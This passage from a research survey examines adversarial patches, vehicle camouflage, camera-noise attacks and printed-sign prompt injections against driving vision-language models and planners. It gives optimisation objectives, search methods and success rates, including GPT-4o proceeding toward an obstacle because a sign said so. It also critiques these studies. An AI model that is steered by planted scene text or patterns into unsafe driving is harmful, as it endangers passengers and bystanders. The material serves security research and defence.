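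GPT-4o also scored each answer's similarity to the target text from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. In a separate planning test, the models chose between braking, accelerating, turning and going straight, and success rates ranged from 10.3% to 38.5%. The threshold for this test was 0.7, but the scoring guide gives 0.7 or more to an answer that mentions a stop sign in a traffic context, even if it doesn't say that the vehicle stops, so some of these successes may not be decisions to brake.

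The image-file results also depend on conditions that a poster can't meet. The search optimises a separate patch for each image, using the exact view the model will see, and takes about two and a half minutes. The patch starts as a copy of the surface underneath and may differ from it by only 16 of 255 levels, less than half the colour shift that Athalye and colleagues allowed for in printing. Blurring the image barely weakened the attack (38.5% on GPT-4o) and JPEG compression weakened it somewhat (33.9%), so the faint pattern survives some processing, but neither test involved paper or daylight.

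None of the eight comparison methods uses a plain picture of a stop sign in the same place. *PhysPatch* notes that patches made by feature matching show traces of the target object. An ordinary picture might deceive the models more often, though a driver would notice it. Without that baseline, it's hard to say how much the optimisation contributes beyond making a stop sign less visible to people.

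#### The printed test

Guo and colleagues tested printed patches in ten street scenes. For this test, they added a printability score and a smoothness term, and varied the patch's size from 0.25 to 1.25 times the original, its rotation by up to 20 degrees, and its brightness and contrast. They then placed the printed patches in the scenes and photographed the result with a phone. The conference paper shows one successful example, and the counts are in the extended version.

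| Model | Success on 992 image files | Ten scenes, image file | Ten scenes, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-90B | 37.2% | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.5% | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.4% | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Across the four models, printing the patches reduced successes from 15 of 40 to 8 of 40. Successes for the strongest earlier attack fell from 8 to 2. Printing lowered the count for every model, but two successes in ten scenes could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The test shows that a printed patch can make some commercial VLMs report a stop sign in a still photograph. No vehicle drove past the patches, so the test didn't measure how long the effect lasts during an approach.

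### The Universal Camouflage Attack: a texture for a whole vehicle

A flat patch looks narrower when the camera sees it at an angle. Kong and colleagues avoid this by covering an entire car with the pattern, so that some of it faces the camera from every direction. Their Universal Camouflage Attack (UCA) renders a 3D car with a candidate texture and passes the image to Dolphins. Because the renderer is differentiable, UCA can trace a change in the model's features back to individual points on the texture.

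The loss ignores the model's answer. It compares the features of the car in its normal paint with those of the car in the adversarial texture and makes them as different as possible. Kong and colleagues call this the feature divergence loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_d=\sum_{l}\frac{\alpha_l}{|Z_l|}\sum_{i\in Z_l}\cos\big(F_l(\text{clean})_i,\ F_l(\text{adv})_i\big)$$

$F_l$ is the features at layer $l$, and $\alpha_l$ is that layer's weight, which is 0.4 for the encoder and 0.6 for the projector (also called the alignment layer). $Z_l$ contains only the features whose similarity has already dropped below a threshold, which focuses the search on features that respond to the texture. A second term penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The loss doesn't include any question or answer, so one texture should affect the model's answers whatever the passenger or the software asks.

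The training set consisted of 6,000 images from the CARLA simulator, taken from eight compass directions, three camera heights and two distances, 5 m and 10 m. To keep the texture effective when the car looks small, Kong and colleagues cropped and rescaled these images so that the car appeared at several sizes, which they call multi-scale training. Sampling the lowest camera angle more heavily raised the success rate for planning answers from 69% to 73%, and multi-scale training then raised it to 78%.

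| Texture on the car | Planning | Prediction | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best earlier attack for each task | 36% | 40% | 18% |
| UCA | 78% | 56% | 28% |

The figures are the shares of trials in which the texture made Dolphins' answer worse on each type of question. The low figure for perception is odd for an attack on the encoder. If wrong tokens corrupt everything computed from them, scene descriptions should fail at least as often as driving advice. But Dolphins mostly still described the scene correctly and gave bad advice. Perhaps planning answers flip more easily because they have fewer options, but the experiments don't show whether this is the reason.

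Kong and colleagues chose to attack features partly because a random texture already shifted the projector's output noticeably. The random texture also changed the wording of the answers. Their average similarity score fell to 0.60, where identical text scores 1, compared with 0.41 for UCA. Yet the random texture never produced a wrong answer. Large changes in features or wording can therefore be harmless, and a feature loss is only a rough guide to whether the car is in danger.

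The camera angles favour the attack. The camera looked down on the car at 22.5, 45 or 67.5 degrees, while a windscreen camera at ordinary height looks down on a car 10 m ahead at about 4 degrees. If the stated distance runs along the line of sight, even the 22.5-degree view puts the camera nearly 4 m above the car at 10 m. UCA already performed poorly at 22.5 degrees, and the tests included no lower angle. Success fell from 78% at 5 m to 56% at 10 m, the longest distance tested.

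The experiments used only renderings, and nobody painted or wrapped a real car. Training randomly varied cropping and scale but did not simulate ink, gloss or curved vinyl. Kong and colleagues also conclude that the attack remains effective mainly when the attacker has access to the model's internals, so the "universal" in its name applies only to questions and viewpoints.

### The same planners under digital noise and under patches

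In Kong and colleagues' tests, the texture was far more effective than faint noise spread over the whole image, which succeeded in no more than 8% of trials on any type of question. They suggest that a driving VLM attends mainly to roads and vehicles, so most of the noise has little effect. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) found the reverse on four planners that are not VLMs. These planners turn camera images into a path without using words, choosing from a fixed set of candidate paths as the selection heads in some driving VLMs do.

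The DERAIL attack has full access to each planner. Its loss scores the planned path itself, rewarding driving ahead regardless of traffic, drifting towards the road's edge and braking abruptly. The digital version changes each pixel of the front camera's image by up to 8 of 255 levels, with new noise for every frame. The patch version can use any colours. It covers half the width and half the height of the nearest suitable vehicle, 5 to 10 m away, and the same patch must work in every frame of a recorded drive.

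| Planner | Score lost to noise | Score lost to patch | Collisions with noise | Collisions with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 60.0% | 13.4% | 1.0% → 38.4% | 1.3% → 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 80.1% | 2.9% | 11.3% → 50.7% | 9.3% → 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 72.9% | 7.4% | 9.5% → 45.0% | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 39.8% | 3.3% | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.7% → 2.9% |

The score combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. GTRS-DP lost four fifths of its score to the noise and less than 3% to the patch. A digital result evidently can't predict how a planner will fare against a patch, or even which planner is weakest, since DiffusionDrive was the most damaged by patches but only the third most damaged by noise. The two halves of the table don't use exactly the same scenes because the patch needs a vehicle close by, so the collision rates without an attack also differ.

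Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the gap to the patch having to work in every frame, but their follow-up tests suggest that losing control over the whole image mattered more. When they replaced the fresh noise with one fixed noise pattern over the whole front image, the planners still lost 28% to 76% of their score. For GTRS-DP, the fixed pattern was slightly more damaging than fresh noise (75.6% against 73.8%). The attack on that planner became much weaker only when it had to fit on one vehicle and withstand random rotation, shearing and rescaling.

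The attack success rates in this study give a very different impression, because they count any scene in which the score drops at all as a success. The optimised patches succeeded in 51% to 69% of scenes, but patches of random colours also succeeded in 42% to 55%, even though they lowered the average score by at most half a percent. On a single drive, the optimised patches reached a 100% success rate on all four planners. The collision rates for that drive are multiples of one twelfth, so it probably contributed about twelve scenes, and a rise from 16.7% to 33.3% would mean two more collisions.

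DERAIL also provides a test of whether disturbing the encoder is enough. Bouzidi and colleagues ran an attack with the same budget that only pushed the encoder's features apart. It lowered the three GTRS planners' scores by 19% to 23% but didn't lower DiffusionDrive's. An attack aimed at the choice of path lowered the GTRS planners' scores two to four times as much. These planners have no language model, so the result doesn't carry over directly to VLMs. But it is consistent with the finding that a random texture didn't harm Dolphins. Both suggest that an attack has to change the features in a way that leads to a different decision.

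### What "physically realisable" covers

The papers on PhysPatch, UCA and DERAIL all describe their patterns as physically realisable. The experiments behind the phrase have little in common.

| Attack | What the team simulated | What the team built |
|---|---|---|
| PhysPatch | Patches pasted into 992 recorded street images, one per image | Printed patches, photographed in ten street scenes |
| UCA | A texture on a 3D car in CARLA, seen from above at 5 m and 10 m | Nothing |
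| DERAIL | A patch pasted over vehicles in recorded camera images | Nothing |

DERAIL's patch is the least like a physical object, because the program pastes it flat over the vehicle in the image without fitting it to the bodywork or matching the scene's lighting. Bouzidi and colleagues simulate the car's movement along the planned path, but they score each path from a recorded frame, so the patch is never shown from the car's new position. UCA gets perspective and the shape of the car right because the simulator renders the texture as part of the scene. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), which edits flat images of vehicles, names geometry, material and viewpoint as the advantages of such 3D methods. A renderer can reproduce all three, but its accuracy depends on how well the paint and camera are modelled.

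Research on conventional perception separates optimising a texture from printing it. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) assumes an attacker who optimises a texture in a simulator, where the exact position of every vehicle is known, then prints it and applies it to a real vehicle. The attacker can't adjust the texture after that. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) also uses a fixed texture, but exploits the way the following car's view of it changes as the two vehicles move. It optimises the texture to produce a sequence of errors that makes the camouflaged vehicle appear to cut in, so that the car behind brakes. UCA and PhysPatch are both designed to withstand changes of view, and neither was tested on a sequence of views from an approaching car.

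## Can words on a sign steer a driving VLM?

Printing, distance and resizing weaken fine patterns, but a word keeps its meaning through most of those changes. It can be read in any typeface, in many colours and with blurred edges. An attacker who uses words therefore gets much of the robustness that a patch designer has to build in with expectation over transformation.

Letters must still be large enough in the camera image for the model to read. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) gave four VLMs harmful requests as text on a plain background. Success was lowest at a font size of 6 pixels and levelled off at about 10 to 12. Capitals in a 10-pixel font are roughly 7 pixels tall. If that carries over to street scenes, capitals 30 cm tall become readable about 70 m away in a frame 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, but only about 12 m away if the software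 scales the frame down to 336 pixels wide.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* tested text of different sizes on objects such as bags and posters in a simulated city. GPT-4o's output contained the attacker's word in 92% of trials when the object filled 13% of the image, 84% when it filled 5%, and 8% when it filled 3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 72% to zero when the object shrank from 13% to 5% of the image, although volunteers still rated the smaller text 4 out of 5 for legibility. To fill 5% of the 60-degree camera's frame, a square board has to be about 1.9 m wide at 10 m and 5.8 m wide at 30 m. An ordinary 0.75 m sign fills less than 1% at 10 m. Because the test used whole sentences, a sign with one or two words could be much smaller.

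### Why a model may treat text as an instruction

Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*, trace the weakness to the way VLMs learn. A VLM predicts each new token from the text so far and the image together:

$$P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},\,v_1,\dots,v_m)$$

The $x$ terms are text tokens and the $v$ terms are image tokens. Training uses the same objective for both and does not distinguish words the user typed from words in the image. Chung and colleagues argue that text in the image can therefore match the question more closely than the rest of the scene and dominate the answer. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for instance by training a model differently.

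A driving model can't avoid the problem by ignoring text, because it has to respond to road signs and might otherwise drive into a closed road. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this difficulty "trust boundary confusion". Ordinary software can keep trusted commands apart from outside data, but a driving model should let a "Road Closed" sign override the passenger's instruction and not let an arrow on an advertisement do the same. The camera image doesn't record who put either one there, so anyone with a printer could direct a model that follows all text.

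### From labelled objects to traffic scenes

Research on typographic attacks began with CLIP, the image encoder that PhysPatch uses as a surrogate. According to *QuISE* (2026), Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that a misleading label could make CLIP classify a picture by the label instead of its content. A year later, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau linked this to how CLIP mixes written and visual concepts. The weakness is common among vision-language models. Misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average across the 99 models tested with the SCAM benchmark, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots.

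A generative VLM answers questions and recommends actions, so text in the scene can supply its answer, whereas the worst result with a classifier is a wrong label. To apply this to traffic, Chung and colleagues gave a language model a question about a street scene and the correct answer, and had it write a false answer of at most ten words. A program then edited that text into the image, either on the background (streets, buildings, bus stops) or on moving objects such as vehicles. They also tried adding words that presented the text as the answer, and joining several false answers together.

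One study tested four open models on 1,000 questions from LingoQA, a set of real driving scenes, and on more than 300 questions about simulated scenes. Its main measure was the share of answers that stayed exactly the same under attack. This share was 32% to 52% on LingoQA and 17% to 35% on counting questions. When the text combined false answers to several questions, only 1% to 4% of the counting answers stayed the same.

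Adding the instruction words weakened the combined attack on counting questions, leaving 7% to 14% of answers intact, but strengthened it on questions about particular objects. Those questions were harder to attack in general, and attacks on them often needed text both on the object and elsewhere in the image.

These figures show that answers change easily, but they are weaker evidence that the car would be in danger. Exact matching counts a rephrased correct answer as wrong, and the tests included no comparison with irrelevant text. In one example, Qwen-VL recommended a dangerous action, then reconsidered as it went through the risks. The "semi-realistic" examples of text on signs and buildings were edited images, not prints.

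In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) examined which words mislead a model and where they have the most effect. They inserted four kinds of text into the pictures for 100 questions that the open model LLaVA had answered correctly. The most effective text was both a plausible answer to the question and related to something in the picture. In two further examples, text had the strongest effect near the object the question asked about.

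Their method, presented at CVPR 2025, automates both choices. GPT-4o uses the image, question and correct answer to pick a wrong answer of one to three words, and selects a surface from a numbered map of the scene. GPT-4o then reviews the plan, and an image generator draws the words onto that surface so that they look as if they belong there.

On LingoQA, the attack raised GPT-4o's share of wrong answers from 47.1% to 73.4%. The 26-point increase is a better measure of the attack than the final error rate, since nearly half the answers counted as wrong before anyone added text. Simply placing a wrong answer in the centre of the image gave an error rate of 50.9%. The attack raised the error rates of the three open models by about 9 to 14 points. GPT-4o was much harder to mislead in two-choice questions about what an object was, where its error rate rose only from 0.2% to 7.8%.

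For a physical test, Cao and colleagues printed the words, put them up in four scenes and took new photographs. The paper shows the models' answers but gives no success rate. The attacker also needs to know the exact image, the question and the correct answer. Someone who puts up a roadside sign can't design new words for every frame, so the same sign has to work from many positions.

### CHAI: one sign for many views

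Burbano and colleagues built CHAI around that requirement. Their attacker can put up a sign or a display but can't touch the vehicle or break into its software. The attacker has no access to the model's weights or training data, but can send it images beforehand and see its answers. CHAI also assumes the attacker knows the task and the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to the model. Burbano and colleagues say such prompts often appear in product documents or leak.

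This last assumption matters because the search draws words from the prompt. In one test, a drone looks for a police car that matches a written description, and the attack puts a near copy of that description on a civilian car. The driving test used the published DriveLM questions as instructions, but a carmaker's own prompt would be harder to obtain.

If $\pi$ stands for the sign's wording and appearance, the attack looks for the one design that gives the desired answer on as many of $n$ images as possible:

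$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{I}\big(f(p,\,g(I_i;\pi)),\,y_i^t\big)$$

The function $g$ pastes the sign into image $I_i$, $f$ is the target model with prompt $p$, and $y_i^t$ is the answer the attacker wants. $\mathcal{I}$ is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The sum resembles expectation over transformation, but it runs over different pictures instead of random changes to one object. Computing it requires only the model's final answers, so the attack can run through a commercial interface.

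#### Wording first, then appearance

Even a one-word sign could use any of hundreds of thousands of English words, so the search has two stages. In the first, another language model receives a summary of the task, the number of cameras, the target model's prompt, the attacker's aim and a word limit, and generates a short phrase. The program puts the phrase on a high-contrast sign, pastes the sign into the training images and records how often the target model gives the answer the attacker wants. The other model then receives that score and its earlier attempts, and generates a new phrase. Burbano and colleagues stopped after ten phrases to limit the cost.

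The second stage searches over these phrases and the colours of the letters and background together. It uses the cross-entropy method, which divides the possible designs into regions $C_1,\dots,C_m$ and gives each region a probability of containing the best one. In each round the program draws designs at random, tests them, keeps the best and updates the probabilities:

$$\alpha_{h+1,j}=\frac{\sum_i \mathcal{I}(\pi_i\in C_j)\,\gamma_i}{\sum_i \gamma_i}$$

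Here $\alpha_{h+1,j}$ is the new probability of region $j$, the sums run over the designs that were kept, and the weights $\gamma_i$ correct for some designs being more likely to be drawn than others. A region that produced many good designs gets a higher probability, so the next round draws more designs from it. The general definition of the attack also includes the sign's position, rotation and typeface, but the main experiments optimised only the phrase and the colours.

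Burbano and colleagues ran the attack with one part missing to find out which stage mattered more. They tested driving and two drone tasks: choosing a safe roof for an emergency landing and finding the police car.

| Task and model | Optimised colours, no search for the best wording | Searched wording, plain colours | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, GPT-4o | 58% | 66% | 84% |
| Driving, InternVL | 43% | 51% | 55% |
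| Landing, GPT-4o | 6% | 26% | 73% |
| Landing, InternVL | 26% | 59% | 66% |
| Police car, GPT-4o | 0% | 87% | 92% |
| Police car, InternVL | 41% | 85% | 93% |

The figures are shares of model outputs, and the driving rows cover only signs meant to make the car proceed. Burbano and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than appearance. The police-car results support this strongly, since no choice of colours made the wrong words work on GPT-4o. The driving results are weaker evidence because the driving test in the first column used a random phrase from the same list of ten, so the wording had already gone through part of the search. For landing with GPT-4o, neither wording nor appearance did much alone, and the attack needed both.

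Colour may matter for driving as well. In one scene with pedestrians crossing, GPT-4o correctly chose to stop when a person held up a sign with the word "Proceed", but chose to proceed when the same word appeared in different colours. This is one example, and the model's answers can vary between runs, but it shows that the obvious word isn't always enough to change the model's decision.

#### Known scenes and new ones

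Burbano and colleagues tested driving on nuScenes street images in which a wrong command could cause a collision. They ran the model eleven times on each unaltered image and took its most common answer as the correct action. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 82% of the images used in the search and 82% of new driving images. With InternVL, the rates were 55% and 51%.

InternVL's 51% overstates the sign's effect, because the model gave the attacker's chosen answer in 33% of cases with no sign. GPT-4o did so in only 2%. The sign therefore added about 80 points for GPT-4o and 18 for InternVL.

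The benefit of optimising over several images is clearest in the landing task. Burbano and colleagues also designed a separate sign for each image, as SceneTAP does. On GPT-4o, these signs succeeded on 84% of the images they were made for, compared with 73% for the shared sign. On new images, their success rate fell to 48%, while the shared sign's was 71%. The success rate of text designed for one photograph is therefore a poor guide to how well a fixed sign would work as the camera moves. The paper doesn't report matching figures for driving, where a sign appears steadily larger as the car approaches.

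CHAI also ran the landing task in AirSim, a drone simulator. This was its only test in which the model's output moved a vehicle. GPT-4o directed the drone to the safer of two roofs in every run without a sign. When the dangerous roof had a sign on it, the model chose that roof in 92% of runs, even though the drone's height and angle changed during the flight.

### The printed test

For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues placed a small robotic car in front of another robot, so that the right command was to stop. They photographed the setting in different lighting, ran the search on those photographs and printed the resulting signs. Then they attached a sign to the obstacle robot or placed it to the side, and took new photographs with the car's camera, varying the lighting and the positions of the robot and the sign. The table compares the results with those of the digital driving test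 on new images.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, new street images | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Printed, on the obstacle robot | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Printed, at the side | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

All these rates count commands the model gave for images, not collisions, although Burbano and colleagues describe a successful attack as one that makes the car drive forward and collide. The rates also don't measure how long the model would keep giving the wrong command as the car approached the sign.

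CHAI's digital and printed tests differ in too many ways to show how much printing weakens the attack, even though the success rate did not drop. In the digital test, the model saw six camera views of a busy street and could choose among several actions. In the printed test, it saw one view of an indoor scene with a single obstacle, and the search had used photographs of that same setting. PhysPatch made a cleaner comparison by testing the same ten scenes before and after printing, and its attack succeeded about half as often after printing. CHAI's results are still good evidence that words work well at short range when printed and seen through a real camera.

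The evidence is also much firmer for GPT-4o than for InternVL. In the paper, InternVL's rate is 42% plus or minus 18 with the sign at the side and 17% plus or minus 13 with no sign, and those ranges overlap. For the photographs without an attack, the team removed both the signs and the objects that held them. A blank board or a sign with unrelated words would have been a better control, because it would separate the effect of the message from the effect of adding an object to the scene.

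Burbano and colleagues tested the effect of weather only digitally, by adding artificial rain to the landing images. The attack success rate with GPT-4o was 72%, about the same as in dry conditions. They did not report a rain test for driving.

### The reasons the model gave

In the printed test, the attack left GPT-4o's description of the scene largely intact but changed its driving decision. In its explanations, the model described the robot ahead, read the sign on it, and noted that the car could hit walls or objects if it moved forward. It still gave the command to proceed, on the grounds that the sign was "suggesting it is safe to move forward".

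In this explanation, GPT-4o used the sign as evidence that the way was clear, not just as an order. Similarly, in a digital scene where people were crossing the road and the sign directed the car left, the model recommended turning left. Its stated reason was that the traffic signal and road markings indicated a left turn. In the landing task, the model's answer described the sign as a "clear indication" that the roof was safe. A VLM's stated reasons may not match the computation behind its answer, but if they do here, looking only for commands in the scene would miss some harmful text, such as false statements that something is safe, which could be just as effective.

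In one example, GPT-4o recommended stopping at a real stop sign, but recommended turning left when the attacker's sign also appeared in the picture, on a nearby structure. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also led it to recommend turning left. Using another language could make an attack less obvious to some bystanders. Burbano and colleagues present these as individual cases and don't give success rates for them.

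Text in a scene can also delay a model's decision without changing it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies words that make a robot's model reason for longer. In a moving car, deciding too late could be as harmful as deciding wrongly.

### Why patches did worse and white-box access added little

An appendix to CHAI tests an ordinary adversarial patch on the landing task. The team had full access to the target, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, and looked for one pattern that would work on many images. A patch covering 5.5% of the image, enough to hide most of the landing area, raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 10%. A patch covering 64% of the image reached only 40%.

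Burbano and colleagues give two reasons. The smaller patch may take up too little of the scene to influence the model. They also optimised the patch for the final answer, but the model listed the buildings and compared the people and obstacles on each roof before choosing one. Optimising for the final word does not make those earlier steps lead to it. Words on a sign can affect those steps, as they did when GPT-4o cited the sign as evidence of safety. In one example with a patch, the model's reasoning filled with meaningless fragments, which suggests that the patch disrupted the output more than it steered it.

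The comparison is weaker evidence in favour of text than it appears, because Burbano and colleagues tested CHAI on GPT-4o and InternVL but not on LLaVA. The patch also came from only one standard method. A different visual attack, the UCA vehicle texture, changed many of Dolphins' planning answers in simulation. The appendix shows that a simple patch aimed at the final answer works poorly against a model that reasons in steps, but it does not show how CHAI would compare with a patch or texture built for VLMs.

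Another appendix gives the attacker access to InternVL's internals. Burbano and colleagues report essentially the same performance as without access, but give no figures.

The set-up may explain this. The white-box version adjusted the colours, position, angle and size of the letters but kept the words fixed. If wording matters most and the letters are already readable, these adjustments can add little. A white-box search over the words could do better, but the experiment didn't include one.

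### Newer attacks and negative results

Unlike CHAI, the attack in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* doesn't require the attacker to know what the user will ask. The attacker has a language model write about 100 candidate sentences, then tests how reliably an open model can read each one in different scenes. The attacker then uses CLIP to estimate which parts of the scene are likely to get the most attention. In navigation tasks with printed text and a camera on a small ground vehicle, the attack's success rate ranged from 80% to 98% across six models from 2024, including 95% on GPT-4o.

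The measure is lenient, however, because a trial counts as a success if the attacker's target word appears anywhere in the output. A model that repeated the sign's text but did not follow it could therefore count as a success. The attack also addresses the model by name. In a small preliminary test, all four models followed text that used the name given in their instructions and ignored text that used a different one. The main experiments gave every model the same name by default, but someone attacking a car would have to know what name, if any, its software used.

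Chang and colleagues got much weaker results when text in the image conflicted with an explicit instruction from the user. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on editing pictures and planning household robot tasks. Most of the models detected over 80% of the text placed in a corner of the image, but reading it often did not change the plan. In one set of results, GPT-5 never followed the misleading text, while GPT-4o followed it in 8% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11.5%.

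For GPT-4o in the editing task, the best combination of attention-getting phrases raised the average success rate of misleading text from 8% to 29%. Adding more warnings and symbols lowered it to 5%, perhaps because they obscured the actual instruction. The success rate for a small Qwen model stayed below 6% throughout.

The difference from CHAI probably comes partly from the task. The prompt in the DriveLM test is about what the car should do and includes no competing command, so a sign can determine the answer. A passenger's instruction might make a driving VLM harder to redirect, though in one edited street scene from Chang and colleagues, a billboard reading "turn right" changed the plan even when the user had asked the car to drive ahead. They also repeated CHAI's drone-landing attack on a Qwen model, which chose the unsafe roof. Both are single examples, so neither gives a success rate.

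GPT-5's resistance to misleading text may not make it safer for driving, because it also followed helpful text in only 3.7% of cases, compared with 65% for GPT-4o. In another of the edited street scenes, an unprotected model ignored a "Road Closed" sign and drove on. A car that behaved like this would be hard to misdirect with words, but it would be unsafe because it would also ignore real warnings. Chang and colleagues improved the balance between resisting misleading text and following helpful text by having one model call extract the text and a second judge whether to trust it before a third made the plan. Running three calls in sequence would add delay in a moving car.

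Some earlier results suggested that models become more vulnerable as they get better at reading. Burbano and colleagues credit GPT-4o's reading ability for CHAI's strong results on new images, and on LingoQA SceneTAP raised GPT-4o's errors more than those of the open models. Across all of SceneTAP's tests, though, GPT-4o was more resistant. Its errors rose by an average of about 18 points, compared with about 31 for the open models. GPT-5 doesn't fit the pattern either, because it read the text well but mostly ignored it. Whether it would also ignore a road sign is uncertain, since a model that is driving has good reason to pay attention to signs. GPT-5 also doesn't resist every kind of injected instruction. *INFUSE* (2026) tested software agents that encounter malicious text while working and found that attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, compared with 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4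 and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

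## What did the tests on physical vehicles measure?

Most of the success rates so far are based on a model's answers to images, but a few teams attacked a model while it drove a vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware, because an attack can fool one component most of the time and still leave the driving unchanged.

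### ADvLM: noise in a vehicle's camera data

Zhang and colleagues built their attack, ADvLM, around two features of driving. A passenger can phrase the same instruction in many ways, and the view changes from frame to frame. The noise $\delta$ therefore has to work for a set of wordings $T$ and a set of frames $V$ at once:

$$\delta=\arg\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{v\in V}\ \sum_{t\in T}\log p\big(y^*\mid v+\delta,\ t\big)$$

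Here $y^*$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants. The team obtained the wordings by having GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model that accepts images, rephrase each instruction. A filter then selected the versions that kept the same meaning in different words.

The program chooses frames using attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives to each part of an image. It starts with the first frame and repeatedly adds the one whose map differs most from the average map of the frames already chosen, to avoid repeating work on near-identical views. A second term in the loss applies random changes of perspective, much as expectation over transformation does.

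The table shows benchmark scores for two driving VLMs' answers, with lower scores meaning the attack did more damage. PGD (projected gradient descent) is the standard way to refine image noise over many small steps.

| Model under attack | No attack | PGD, full access | ADvLM, full access | ADvLM, noise made on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 56.6 | 42.5 | 39.6 | 49.1 |
| Dolphins | 42.6 | 33.6 | 33.0 | 39.5 |

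With full access to the model, ADvLM beat PGD by about three points on DriveLM and by less than one on Dolphins. Only the Dolphins test used several key frames, because DriveLM takes one image at a time.

The evidence for varying the prompts is stronger. When DriveLM was asked each question in five different wordings, PGD lowered its score by only 1.7 points, while ADvLM lowered it by 6.6. But ADvLM had lowered the score by 17 points with the original wording, so most of its effect still depended on the exact words.

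The transferred noise did less than half as much damage as noise made with full access. Noise made on DriveLM still worsened the performance of general-purpose models, lowering GPT-4V's score from 49.9 to 35.1. Two earlier attacks lowered GPT-4V's score by about as much.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked LMDrive in the CARLA simulator, again with full access, and averaged five runs. The simulator's measure of collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.83 to 2.95, and its measure of driving off the road rose from 1.44 to 5.19. A much cruder attack, which computes its noise in a single step, raised the off-road measure to 4.58, so it may not take very refined noise to push this model off the road. The cruder attack caused no more collisions with vehicles than normal.

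#### The test drive

For the physical test, the team fitted a camera to an automated test vehicle on a PIXLOOP-Hooke chassis and used Dolphins to issue the commands. The instruction was always "go straight". The vehicle left its intended route in seven of ten daylight runs with the attack and in none of ten runs without it.

The software computed the noise during the drive and added it directly to the camera data before Dolphins received the image, rather than placing it on an object in the scene. Printing, distance, glare and viewing angle therefore could not weaken the attack. An attacker would need access to the car's data stream to do this. The wording of the instruction never changed, so the test also left one of ADvLM's two ideas unused.

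Only two of the seven deviations triggered a warning and braking within half a second. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an average human reaction time of 2.5 seconds. They don't give the vehicle's speed or how far it strayed, so it is hard to judge whether a safety driver could have corrected the other five.

Ten runs also leave a lot of room for chance. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with a small sample:

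$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

In this formula, $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of runs, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 40% to 89% for 7 of 10, and from 0% to 28% for 0 of 10. These intervals don't overlap. If the attack made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in about three of 1,000 experiments.

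The noise almost certainly changed the driving on that stretch of road, but the true rate could be well below or above 70%. The interval accounts only for chance differences between runs under the same conditions, so it doesn't apply to other roads.

A third set of runs, with random noise of the same strength, would have helped separate the effect of the attack from the effect of degraded images. The clean runs show only that the vehicle drove well on normal images, and the single-step attack in the simulator gives some reason to check whether degradation alone would have changed its driving.

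### CAD: printed patches and two small robots

Wang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ADvLM, designed Cascading Adversarial Disruption (CAD) to work without access to the victim model. CAD uses CLIP as its surrogate model and combines three objectives.

The first aims at the chain of reasoning from perception to planning. GPT-4o starts with a wrong driving decision and works backwards to a prediction and a perception that would justify it. For a car at a red light, the resulting text might state that the light is green, that traffic will keep moving and that the car should drive on. The program then changes the image until CLIP's features for it resemble CLIP's features for that text:

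$$\mathcal L_l = 1-\cos\big(E_v(x+\delta),\,E_t(\hat y)\big)$$

$E_v$ and $E_t$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $x$ is the original image and $\hat y$ is the false account.

The second objective concerns the scene as a whole. CLIP compares the image with two descriptions, "a safe driving scenario" and "an unsafe driving scenario", and gives each a probability. The attack tries to reverse the verdict:

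$$\mathcal L_h = -\log p_{\text{other}}+\log p_{\text{original}}$$

Here $p_{\text{original}}$ is the probability of the description that fitted the clean image better, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the probability of the opposite description. The attack can make a dangerous scene look safe, but it can also make a safe scene look dangerous, which might only make the car brake for no reason.

The third objective pushes the altered image's features away from those of the original:

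$$\mathcal L_d=\cos\big(E_v(x+\delta),\,E_v(x)\big)$$

The search minimises $0.75\,\mathcal L_l+0.05\,\mathcal L_h+0.75\,\mathcal L_d$. Removing any one objective weakened the attack on Dolphins.

#### The simulator result

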